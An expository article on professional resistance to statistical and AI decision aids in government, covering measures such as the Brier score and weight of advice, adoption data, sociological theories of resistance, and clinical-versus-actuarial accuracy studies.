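# Professional resistance and the adoption of AI forecasts and decision aids in government

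## What decision aids are and how reliance on them is measured

A decision aid is a tool that gives an official a prediction, score or recommendation but leaves the formal decision to a person. Governments have used such tools for most of a century, first as printed tables and point scales, then as computer programs, and now also as language models. Professional resistance is reluctance to adopt a tool or act on its output among people who used to make the prediction themselves, such as judges, caseworkers, analysts and economists. Researchers became interested in this resistance because statistical formulas have matched or beaten professional judgement in most comparisons since 1928, yet many professionals continued to work without them. The issue now extends to political, economic and security forecasting because, by 2026, AI forecasters (language models set up to give probabilities for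 future events) performed nearly as well as the best human forecasters on standard questions.

Officials are sometimes wrong to resist a decision aid, but judging whether they are requires knowing what the aid predicts, how accurate it is, and how much their views changed after they saw the prediction.

### Forecasts, risk scores and recommendations

When a national weather service puts the chance of rain in the capital tomorrow at 70%, it forecasts an event that anyone can observe, so anyone who keeps the forecasts can check them. The same is true of a probability that inflation will pass 4% or that a ceasefire will hold until June.

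A risk score is an estimate of how likely a single person or case is to turn out badly. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) describes Brazil's Alice system, which scans public purchasing and flags signs of fraud, error and waste. In 2023 it scanned nearly 191,000 acquisitions and prompted 203 audits. A flag like this is a risk score with very few categories. It is harder to check than a rain forecast, because auditors who look mainly at flagged contracts learn little about fraud in the others.

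A recommendation goes further than a prediction because it includes advice on what the official should do. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used the Risk Classification Assessment, which recommends to an officer whether to detain or release a person facing deportation. Any such recommendation depends on a view about which mistake is worse. Two agencies could agree that someone has a 20% chance of missing a hearing and still set different thresholds for detention, so an officer can accept the prediction and reasonably reject the advice. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* also lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as separate outputs in its definition of an AI system. A system that makes the decision itself is no longer a decision aid.

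Ministers often want a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event assuming that another event or a policy happens. For example, a minister might want to know the probability that unemployment passes 6% if the government raises a tax, and the probability if it does not. Analysts can score only the forecast whose condition is met, because the other has no outcome to compare it with.

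### Clinical judgement and mechanical prediction

Psychologists use "clinical judgement" to mean combining information about a case in one's head, as professionals usually do. The term comes from the clinic, but it also applies to a parole board member who reads a file and forms an impression. Mechanical prediction (also "actuarial" or "statistical" prediction) means combining information by a fixed rule, table, equation or program. A clerk can do this by hand, adding two points for a previous conviction, subtracting one for steady work and looking up the total in a table.

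The distinction is about how information is combined, whatever its source, so an equation can include an interviewer's impression that a prisoner seems remorseful. Professionals can therefore keep a large role in a mechanical system as observers, while losing the task many of them value most, which is putting the observations together.

AI forecasters only partly fit the mechanical category. No person combines the information, but a language model may give two different probabilities when asked the same question twice, and nobody can read its rule on a page as the clerk can read the table.

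### Four steps inside "adoption"

"Adoption" can mean four different things: an agency acquires a tool, its staff consult it, they give its output some weight in forming their own view, or the decision follows the tool's advice. Acquiring a tool does not guarantee any of the other three.

In Japan's central government, many officials rarely or never consult the AI tools their organisations have acquired. By the end of 2025 every ministry had started using generative AI, and 18 of 25 had opened it to the whole organisation, according to デジタル庁's *令和７年度第３回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026), a progress report from Japan's Digital Agency. The agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026) describes a trial that offered an assistant called Gennai to about 180,000 officials from May 2026. That summer the agency surveyed staff at the bodies with access, and 6,439 replied. Of these, 3,078 used Gennai at least once a week,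 2,012 rarely or never used it, and 1,349 had not registered, according to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026).

Very little of this non-use looks like refusal on principle. Of the 3,361 non-users and near non-users, who could give several reasons, 1,166 did not know how to use the tool and 925 saw no need for it in their work. Another 994 regularly used a different AI service, so people who rarely use one tool may use another heavily. Gennai is a general assistant that people use largely for drafting, and officials might respond differently to a forecasting tool.

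Managers' support seems to matter at this second step. In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, Makridis reports Gallup survey results for American public bodies that have adopted AI. Among employees whose managers strongly supported using AI, 65% used it frequently, compared with 37% where support was low. The difference does not show that support increases use, since managers may be most supportive where the tools suit the work.

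Using a tool does not prove that someone trusts it. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Using it, not trusting it*, reports a survey of 130 Scottish public-sector staff who routinely used AI and rated their trust in it at 4.5 out of 10 on average. The sample is small, and a trust rating measures attitude, not behaviour. Someone who answers "four" may still paste AI-written text into a briefing without reading it.

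The third step can also happen without the fourth. Suppose an official opens an inquiry only when the chance of fraud seems to be above 50%. The official starts at 30%, sees a tool's figure of 60% and moves to 40%. The tool changed the official's estimate, but the official still doesn't open an inquiry. An official who would have refused an application anyway also counts as following a recommendation to refuse, so a high rate of agreement tends to overstate a tool's influence. Researchers working from case records often have to rely on overrides, meaning decisions that depart from what the tool recommended.

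The steps do not always come in order, either. Public servants sometimes use personal accounts with commercial chatbots that their agency never acquired, a practice the OECD calls "shadow AI". A decision can also follow a recommendation that nobody considered, as when a busy clerk accepts the default on the screen.

### The Brier score

To say how much weight a forecast deserves, one first needs a measure of how good the forecaster is. The usual one is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all the questions:

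Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so a forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25. The last column below gives the average score over many events that each have a true chance of 70%.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average when the true chance is 70% |
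|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Forecasters score best on average when they report the probability they believe. If someone thinks the chance is 70% but announces 90% to sound decisive, their expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, which is no better than if they had said 50%. Because that gap is small, it takes many questions to separate a good forecaster from a mediocre one. A single miss is almost no evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

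Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. If a type of crisis breaks out in one week out of a hundred, an analyst who knows only that base rate and says "1%" every week averages a Brier score of about 0.01. Comparing a tool with an official is therefore fair only if both answer the same questions at the same time. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for the event and for its absence, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. Some forecasting tournaments still report scores that way.

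### Weight of advice

The second measure concerns the person receiving the forecast. Weight of advice is how far someone moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The official who went from 30% to 40% after seeing 60% moved 10 points out of a possible 30, a weight of one third. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, one means they adopted it fully, and one half means they moved halfway toward it.

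The measure requires a first estimate that the person wrote down before seeing the advice. Experimenters can easily arrange that, but in an office where the risk score is on the front page of the file, no unaided estimate exists. The measure is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero, even though the advice may well have made the official more confident.

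### Too little weight and too much

What would the right weight be? A simple case gives a feel for it. A planner and a program each estimate next winter's asylum claims. Neither leans high or low on average, and their errors have nothing to do with each other. The blend with the smallest expected squared error then gives the program this weight:

planner's mean squared error ÷ (planner's mean squared error + program's mean squared error)

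If the planner and the program are equally accurate, the program's forecast should get a weight of one half. If the planner's typical error is twice the program's, the ratio of their squared errors is four to one, and the program's forecast should get 0.8. If the program's typical error is twice the planner's, its forecast should get 0.2.

As a rough guide, these weights imply that the official who started at 30% and saw 60% should finish at 45% if the tool is as accurate as the official, 54% if it is more accurate, and 36% if it is less accurate. The official's actual answer of 40% gives the tool too little weight in the first two cases and too much in the third. An observer therefore needs to know how accurate both the official and the tool are before calling the move to 40% resistance or credulity.

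When a planner is less accurate than a program, the planner's estimate is useful mostly if it draws on different information. If both estimates are based on the same reports, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the planner's errors are typically twice as large as the program's. The right weight for the program's estimate is 0.8 if the errors are uncorrelated, but it rises to 1 if their correlation is 0.5, and the planner's estimate then adds nothing.

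Algorithm aversion is under-reliance, which means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it make a mistake. Automation bias is a form of over-reliance in which people follow a machine's output even though other available information shows that it is wrong. This second definition is stricter because it requires contrary information to be available. An official who accepts a fraud flag despite having proof of payment shows automation bias, but one who follows a mistaken forecast that nothing in the file contradicts does not. An auditor who passes over an obviously odd contract because the system raised no alarm also shows automation bias.

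Under these definitions, refusing a tool can be correct. The tool may predict the wrong outcome. For example, a score trained on arrests estimates who will be arrested, which depends partly on where the police patrol, but an official deciding about public safety needs to know who is dangerous. Or the official may have information that the tool lacks, such as a phone call an hour ago about a minister's resignation, or the discovery that the record belongs to another person with the same name. Most officials who override a tool believe they are in this position. Finding out whether they are requires comparing the outcomes of many overrides with what the tool would have got right in the same cases.

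### How widely governments use AI

The OECD reported in 2026 that 35 of 36 member countries used AI in at least one area of government. A country needed only one project to count. AI was used for internal processes in 86% of the countries and for public services in 75%, but for policymaking, where forecasts of public events would mostly belong, in 36%. The data run to the end of 2024 and exclude Germany and the United States.

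The United States federal government keeps an inventory of its AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611, up 105% in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, which implies a higher figure for 2024. Neither rate is a good guide to how officials behave. By the Brookings count, nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were still pilots or earlier. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 9% of all entries were tools that agencies had already retired. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it changed what it reported. The inventory also omits the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, which do much of the government's security forecasting.

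The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* reports common everyday software tools by estimated number of licences, which indicates how many staff have access to them. Staff surveys measure use, but not reliance. Makridis found that 43% of American public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, and 21% at least several times a week.

The closest thing to a count of the fourth step is the number of uses that federal agencies label "high-impact", meaning that the output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies gave 445 uses this label in 2025, but they interpreted "principal basis" differently. Brookings notes that Immigration and Customs Enforcement withheld the label where the output was not the principal basis, while Customs and Border Protection applied it to tools that it said were not the sole basis for any action. The label also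 describes only a tool's intended role. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), has reporting fields for vendors, training data, testing, operator training and appeals, but none for how often staff open a tool, how far they shift their judgments towards its output or how often they override it.

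## Theories of why professions accept or resist prediction tools

Override rates and weight of advice measure how far officials rely on a tool, but not why. Paul Meehl, the American psychologist who did most to start comparisons between formulas and professionals, attributed much of the resistance to individual motives such as fear of losing one's job. Sociologists and political scientists have looked more at the official's position, including who else wants the work and who takes the blame for a mistake. Most of their books predate AI forecasters, so applying their theories to AI forecasting takes some extrapolation. But the theories imply different patterns of use, so records from courts, welfare offices and ministries can provide evidence against them.

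### Competition for work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for jurisdiction, a recognised claim to control a kind of work. Examinations, associations and codes of ethics help a profession, but they do not protect its jurisdiction once another group has learned to do its work. A contest often starts with a disturbance such as a new technology. Nnona (2006) explains in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* that the disturbance either weakens the group that holds the jurisdiction or strengthens a rival enough to challenge it.

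Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. When a foreign ministry analyst reads that a country's soldiers have gone unpaid and crowds are gathering in its capital, diagnosis is recognising these reports as signs of a possible coup. Inference is reasoning about what will probably follow, which takes skill when the diagnosis doesn't make the answer obvious. Treatment is advising what to do, perhaps bringing embassy families home. An AI forecaster that puts the chance of a coup by June at 12% takes over the inference. The analyst still chooses the question and decides what to advise, although someone could ask a language model to do those things too.

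In this theory, a profession defends its work mainly through abstract knowledge. A group with a general theory of its subject can redefine a problem, explain why a rival's method fails to address it and claim new problems as they appear. A unit whose skill amounts to a checklist of warning signs lacks this defence because anyone can copy the checklist. A profession is also vulnerable if its practitioners treat every case as unique and cannot show outsiders any method. Easily measured results add to the risk because outsiders can then judge the profession without its help. A ministry that starts keeping Brier scores, for example, gives its analysts' rivals a way to demonstrate their skill.

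Expertise can be built into objects as well as held by people. Abbott (1998), in *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, pointed out that printed forms had let people avoid lawyers for centuries and that calculating machines had replaced clerks since the late nineteenth century. Such objects had not seriously threatened the professions, because they took over mainly the dullest work, often stayed under the experts' control and could not improve themselves. Abbott also observed that there was not yet an automated way to summarise qualitative information, and expected scholarship and librarianship to change radically if one arrived. Language models now do this. Forecasting from news reports is also not among the duller parts of an analyst's job, so the limited effect of forms and calculators is weak evidence that language models will not threaten analysts.

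The analysts are competing with whoever builds and runs the forecasting tool, for instance a central data unit, because a tool cannot itself hold a jurisdiction. Abbott described several ways such disputes end, and each could plausibly happen in the ministry.

| Settlement | Terms | In the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | One group does the work and keeps others out | The data unit takes over all forecasting, or the analysts keep it all |
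| Subordination | One group works under another's direction | Data scientists run the forecaster when analysts ask them to |
| Intellectual control | One group owns the knowledge and lets others practise | The data unit sets the method and analysts produce the forecasts |
| Division of labour | Equals split the tasks | The data unit forecasts asylum claims and analysts forecast coups |
| Advisory control | One group may interpret or modify another's work | Analysts attach a comment to the data unit's probability |
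| Division by client | Each group serves different people | The minister hears from analysts and regional offices use the software |

According to the summary of the theory in *Evolving academic library specialities* (Cox and Corrall, 2013), the groups fight over these terms in the workplace, in public opinion and in law. In the ministry, the workplace would probably change first. Analysts in a hurry would consult the forecaster, data scientists would learn some politics, and the two jobs would become harder to tell apart. Next, the data unit might publish its scores to win over ministers and the press. A formal rule about whose probability goes into the briefing would probably come last.

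Greater accuracy would help the data unit but would not guarantee that it wins. American accountants spent years trying to offer legal services in joint firms with lawyers. In July 2000 a commission of the American Bar Association recommended allowing this, but the association's delegates voted the proposal down. Nnona dates the end of the accountants' push to Enron and the accounting scandals that followed, which ruined their credibility. Neither the vote nor the scandals tested which profession gave clients better legal advice.

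The Canadian government's public list of its AI systems mostly describes tools that are subordinate to professionals. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of that list, found that trained practitioners keep the authority to decide throughout. For example, legal research tools assist government lawyers, and a security screening tool flags concerns for officers who make the final decision. But the study also found that many of the systems turn professional expertise into fixed criteria and workflows. Like the American "high-impact" label, the list describes only intended roles.

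Abbott's theory implies that professionals will accept a tool they control, especially for routine work, and resist an equally accurate one that brings in a rival group. Evidence that analysts resist their own tools just as strongly would count against the theory. Cox and Corrall suspect that Abbott's emphasis on competition reflects the 1980s and suits modern organisations less well because they value partnership. The objection has some merit, but a group that expects to gain work also has good reason to talk about partnership.

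### Distrust from outside

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that experts with secure standing prefer to rely on judgement, while officials adopt fixed rules of calculation when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to have their judgement accepted. Even people who calculate for a living may defend discretion. In 1853, when a British parliamentary committee sought a standard test of whether life insurers were sound, leading actuaries replied that the question needed an experienced actuary's judgement.

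By contrast, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans dams and flood defences, included some figures for costs and benefits in its reports on the country's major river basins, which Congress told it to study in 1927. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then made formal benefit-cost analysis compulsory, as the National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) recounts.

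Yet the Corps had little reason to standardise its methods while people accepted its figures. Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* dates the change to about 1940, when utility companies and railroads began to attack the numbers. Other federal agencies that built water projects also counted benefits in their own ways, and their feuds with the Corps created pressure for common rules. Porter (2007) emphasises in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* that engineers were using the method before economists joined them. That order is good evidence for the theory. If the Corps had adopted strict rules because economists had shown them to be better, the economists should have come first.

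Porter's *Trust in Numbers* describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". A rule can do this only if critics can check that officials followed it. Porter's argument implies that an agency under attack will prefer a simple published points scale to a more accurate system that nobody can inspect. This puts AI forecasters at a disadvantage, which an agency could partly offset by publishing the forecasts and their accuracy scores. The argument also implies that secure professions will be slow to adopt either kind of tool. Judges in Pennsylvania, who overwhelmingly ignore a sentencing risk score, fit this pattern, but Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) attributes their behaviour to organisational causes.

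Adopting quantitative methods does not always end distrust. People in the Chehalis Basin in Washington State have fought over flood control for more than a century, and an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that benefit-cost analysis added to the dispute instead of settling it. Relying on a number to satisfy critics can also make the number worse. The National Research Council advised the US Army Corps of Engineers against using benefit-cost analysis as its only criterion, partly because this pushes analysts towards more precision than their accuracy justifies.

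Porter's theory would be hard to defend if secure professions generally adopted prediction tools before less secure ones did, or if agencies responded to hostile scrutiny by relying more on expert judgement.

### Front-line discretion and the people who write the software

Porter's engineers worked on one large project at a time, but many risk scores go to officials such as caseworkers and police officers, who handle hundreds of individual cases. In his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the everyday decisions of these "street-level bureaucrats" effectively become public policy, because a rule about who counts as available for work means whatever the staff applying it take it to mean. These officials have discretion, but they also have too many cases, so they invent routines and shortcuts to cope. Chang and Brewer (2022) call the position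 paradoxical because it combines professional expertise with dense rules and constant demands from clients.

Lipsky's account can explain both resistance and over-reliance. Caseworkers welcome a score that helps them clear ordinary files quickly, and they may stop reading the files. If the score adds another form, or stops them from helping someone who seems to deserve it, the same caseworkers may ignore the score or adjust their answers until it gives the result they want. Use should therefore depend heavily on workload and on how much effort the tool takes. If overworked and well-staffed offices used the same score in the same way, that would count against the theory.

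Managers can also remove the discretion altogether. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two Dutch agencies. Officials at the student grants department originally decided for themselves how talented and poor each applicant was. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could afford university.

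The department brought in machines in the mid-1960s, at first mainly to store records and print letters. Each automated step forced staff to standardise the one before it. A template for decision letters required fixed categories of decision, and fixed categories required the same information from every applicant. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally in charge, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in great detail. After that, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person examined the case only if the student objected.

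The officers' opinion of the computer plays almost no part in this history. They kept the right to override it until their job disappeared. Meanwhile, discretion passed to the designers and legal staff who turned the law into software, because they had to decide what the law's vague terms meant. An administrative court later rejected the way they had programmed the rule on travel expenses.

Bovens and Zouridis expected such changes where the law has an if-then structure and a central organisation handles thousands of similar cases, provided that legal experts and system designers ally with managers who want efficiency. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. *Digital discretion*, a review of research on computers and front-line work, concludes that how far the technology spreads depends partly on how professionalised the staff are.

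Few political forecasts meet these conditions. No statute sets rules for predicting whether a ceasefire will hold, and a ministry might face the question twice a year. This theory implies that people will keep making the formal decision in such cases for longer than in student grants. But someone still has to define "hold" and choose the probability at which the ministry acts. If a data unit builds both choices into the software, it takes over some of the analysts' discretion, even though it makes no forecasts about the ceasefire.

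Bovens and Zouridis's theory would be weaker if front-line staff kept real power to override in large, rule-based programmes after decades of automation. It would also be weaker if records showed that overrides fell only when the tools became more accurate.

### Blame

The British political scientist Christopher Hood argued in *The Blame Game* (2011) that much of the way governments organise themselves makes sense as an attempt to avoid blame. People blame an official when they see an avoidable harm and think the official was responsible. One defence is to follow a protocol, so that the official can say "I did what the procedure required". A decision aid can provide that protocol, but it can also expose the official to blame by leaving a written warning that the official ignored.

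A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a tool's forecast is that a ceasefire will hold, while the analyst believes it will collapse and gives the tool a probability p of being right. Let F be the blame for following the tool if it is wrong, and O the blame for overriding it if it is right. The expected blame is (1 − p) × F for following and p × O for overriding. An analyst who cares only about blame follows the tool when

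p > F ÷ (F + O)

If an analyst would be blamed equally for wrongly following a tool and wrongly overriding it, they follow it whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If wrongly overriding it brings three times as much blame, they follow it whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right, so they will often follow it when it is probably wrong. If wrongly following it brings three times as much blame, the threshold is 75%. The same analyst could therefore resist a tool in one office and defer to it in another without changing their opinion of it.

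Most officials also care about being right, so the effect should be weaker in practice, but its direction can still be tested. Officials should override less when someone records their overrides and examines the failures, and more when the tool's output stays private. An agency that fears a later inquiry may prefer not to buy a forecaster at all, because an investigator could find every dated probability. If overrides stayed the same when an agency changed who sees them and who answers for them, Hood's theory would explain little about decision aids.

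Blame also depends on what overseers examine. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers distinguished process accountability, which judges people by whether they followed sound procedures, from outcome accountability, which judges them by results. Under process accountability, analysts have little reason to consult a forecasting tool unless the manual requires it. If it does, they have a reason to open the tool and record that they did, even if the forecast doesn't affect their judgment. Outcome accountability gives people a reason to use whatever forecasts best, but when an agency has only a few important questions a year, the results may reflect luck.

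Tetlock and Mellers also described how critics push agencies back and forth. After a missed attack, critics blame analysts for failing to warn, and after a false alarm, for warning too readily. This pressure changes how likely a threat must be before a warning makes sense. If a missed threat counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, analysts should warn whenever the probability is above 10%. If the two errors count equally, the threshold is 50%. An analyst who puts the chance of a coup at 20% should therefore warn under the first standard but not under the second.

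An agency that only issues or withholds warnings can therefore seem to improve when it has only traded missed events for false alarms, or the reverse. Written probabilities let overseers detect this, because they can score the 20% forecast separately from the decision to warn. If this theory is right, agencies that keep such scores over many questions should be the ones that use accurate forecasters. If they still ignored forecasters that were clearly more accurate than their own staff, their overseers' standards could not be the main obstacle.

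### Resistance that protects clients and expertise

In the theories so far, officials resist largely to protect themselves or manage their workload, but resistance might also protect the people a decision affects. Champy, in *Complexity, Routines, and Reflexivity in Professional Work*, stresses that some uncertainty in work with people is irreducible, because each patient has a different body, mind and social situation. This is a good reason to doubt that a fixed rule will suit every case, but a weaker reason to prefer professional judgement, since the same uncertainty limits a doctor who has no more information than the formula uses.

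*Medicine and Law as Model Professions* (2013) argues that professions are needed to protect people whom neither private contracts nor government regulation can reliably protect. A defendant usually cannot tell good legal work from bad, and no regulator can write a rule for every trial, so the defendant depends heavily on the lawyer's sense of duty. By the same reasoning, a caseworker who departs from a prediction tool's score for a client's sake may be doing what the public needs from a professional.

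The second Dutch case illustrates a separate argument, based on due process. Before 1990, a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might persuade the public prosecutor to reduce a speeding fine. The Netherlands then moved these offences into administrative law, with cameras, computers and fixed fines. Bovens and Zouridis report that the prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine for that reason. The new system may well have been more consistent, and it removed officials' prejudices from most cases. But the argument for a driver's right to an individual hearing does not depend on average accuracy, so an accuracy study cannot refute it.

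Novices develop tacit knowledge and judgement through supervised practice on gradually harder tasks. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) warns that AI adoption could disrupt this training by changing entry-level work. A ministry that automated all its simple forecasts might later find that few of its staff could tell when the machine was wrong. The paper recommends managing adoption to preserve the training, rather than resisting AI broadly. Its argument supports having junior analysts write some forecasts unaided much more than it supports a senior analyst ignoring AI forecasts.

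One defence of resistance is that officials have better information than the tool. Researchers can test this by looking at how overrides turned out. If the defence is correct, overrides should be concentrated in cases where the official knew something the tool did not. Evidence that officials are acting out of self-interest does not show that they are wrong, because an analyst who is protecting a job can still be right about whether a coup will happen.

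### Telling the theories apart

Many observations fit several of these theories. A judge who ignores a risk score might be guarding the profession's work, relying on its secure standing or protecting a defendant. Cases where the theories make different predictions are the most informative. Suppose an outside firm offers a forecaster to a weak agency under attack from critics. Porter's theory implies that the agency will take it, provided critics can check the results, while Abbott's implies that the agency's own analysts will fight it. Or suppose a ministry begins to log every override but leaves the same analysts in control of the tool. Hood's theory implies that their behaviour will change a lot, while Abbott's implies that it will change very little.

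| Theory | Uptake is likelier when | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for work (Abbott) | The profession controls the tool, or the work is routine | Professionals resist their own tools as much as a rival's |
| Distrust from outside (Porter) | The agency is weak, critics attack it, and they can check the rule | Secure professions adopt first, or agencies under attack retreat to judgement |
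| Front-line coping (Lipsky) | Caseloads are heavy and the tool saves effort | Workload and effort make no difference to use |
| Discretion moves to designers (Bovens and Zouridis) | Law is if-then, cases are numerous and similar, and the agency is centralised | Front-line staff keep real power to override under those conditions |
| Blame avoidance (Hood) | Overriding wrongly brings more blame than following wrongly | Overrides stay the same when their visibility or the blame changes |
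| Process and outcome accountability (Tetlock and Mellers) | Procedure requires the tool, or overseers score many forecasts | Agencies that score forecasts still ignore clearly better ones |
| Protection of clients and expertise | The tool covers the relevant facts and leaves room for hearings and training | Overrides do worse than the tool, and resistance continues when hearings and training are secure |

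## Statistical formulas against professional judgement: the accuracy studies

These theories leave open whether the tools that professionals resist predict better than the professionals do. Psychologists and criminologists have studied that question since 1928. In a typical study, a formula and a group of professionals make predictions about the same people, usually prisoners, patients or students, and the researcher later checks which predictions came true. Few studies cover wars or elections, so the results apply more directly to caseworkers than to foreign ministry analysts.

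### Parole, college grades and shock treatment

Parole boards made thousands of similar predictions, and the outcomes were recorded. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) describes how American states tried to fit punishment to the individual offender and gradually gave boards wide discretion over release. The boards made little use of statistics. Vold studied about 1,200 cases in Minnesota and observed that parole practice there rested on "common sense judgments". Other states also relied on such judgments.

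Ernest Burgess, a Chicago sociologist, tried counting favourable factors instead. He compared the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons on 21 factors, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man scored one point for each factor on which he fell into a favourable group. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints Burgess's results for 1,000 of the men. The version below merges four of the middle groups.

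| Points | Men | Share who violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 10–13 | 395 | 20.0% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

The top and bottom groups in Burgess's table had very different outcomes, but the table improved yes-or-no predictions only a little. About 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, so predicting success for everybody would be wrong about 285 times. Predicting failure for the two lowest groups and success for everyone else would be wrong 243 times, or 15% less often. Schuessler reports that 22 published parole tables cut errors by an average of only 16%, because most prisoners had scores near the middle.

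The table does somewhat better on Brier scores, where lower is better. Quoting 28.5% for every man scores 0.204, while quoting each group's own rate scores 0.158, about 22% lower. Yes-or-no predictions show less improvement because they class a 2% risk and a 44% risk alike, as successes. All these figures slightly overstate the table's accuracy, since they come from testing it on the same men whose records Burgess used to build it.

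Three prison psychiatrists also judged the men's prospects. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists left a sizeable share of cases undecided, whereas the count produced a prediction for every man. Grove and Meehl conclude that the count, though crude, was superior.

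They are probably right, though the comparison is loose. A psychiatrist who readily predicts failure will tend to be right about the few men marked as safe and wrong about many of those marked as risky, even if the psychiatrist separates good risks from bad as well as the count does. *Parole Prediction* gives no way to check this for Burgess's psychiatrists, but in medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes differences between doctors and rules largely to different thresholds for calling a patient ill. In that case, the choice between doctor and rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

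Theodore Sarbin's study of college grades, published in 1943, compared counsellors' predictions with those of an equation. The equation used two facts about each new student, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of these and much more, including notes from a preliminary interviewer, personality and interest tests, and an eight-page form that covered hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed the student themselves. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and significantly less accurate for men, for whom the equation explained an additional 8% of the variation in grades.

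The most lopsided early result came from psychiatry. In 1941 Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Across all 343 patients, the scale predicted the correct one of five outcomes 81% of the time, compared with 45% for the hospital's psychiatrists. Therapy staff met after treatment to rate the outcomes, and Grove and Meehl suspect that the psychiatrists' predictions influenced those ratings, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were. Many of the scale's items were psychiatrists' impressions, some as speculative as whether a patient had an "anal" or "oral" character. So the psychiatrists apparently noticed useful things about their patients but combined them badly when making predictions.

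Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of statistical formulas with clinicians' judgement in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He counted one as a win for the clinicians, but a critic pointed out the next year that its authors had inflated their statistics. Grove and Meehl later counted it as a tie, which left no study in which the clinicians had won.

### The count of 136 studies

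The book led to many more studies, and William Grove eventually pooled them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of existing research. He included studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical prediction. He found 136 studies, containing 617 comparisons.

He excluded comparisons in which the two methods judged different people, or in which professionals could skip hard cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists had done. He also required that both sides have the same information, or that one have only part of what the other had. The information available favoured the professionals, who in most of the studies had everything that went into the formula and something extra, and in none had less.

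For each study, Grove took the median difference in accuracy between the formula and the professionals, converted to a common scale. He counted one as more accurate only if the difference was at least 0.1 on that scale, roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the professionals were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 64.

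The formula did at least as well as the professionals in 94% of the studies, and the professionals did at least as well as the formula in 53%. Both figures include ties. The second may surprise readers who have heard only that formulas "almost always match or beat" experts, since it means that professionals held their own in about half the studies. Still, if neither method had an edge, the wins should have split about evenly, and a split of 64 to 8 in the formula's favour would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

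Grove and Meehl argue that a tie in accuracy should count in the formula's favour because the formula costs less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But they also describe a case in which the clinician was cheaper, and so preferable in a tie. A commercial computer service in the 1990s charged about $30 to interpret a personality test, which a clinician earning $30 an hour could usually do in 10 to 40 minutes.

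Grove excluded studies that reported only that the two methods did not differ significantly, because they gave no usable figures. This would not have hidden any wins for the professionals, but it probably made near-equal results look rarer than they were. Their true share may be above one half.

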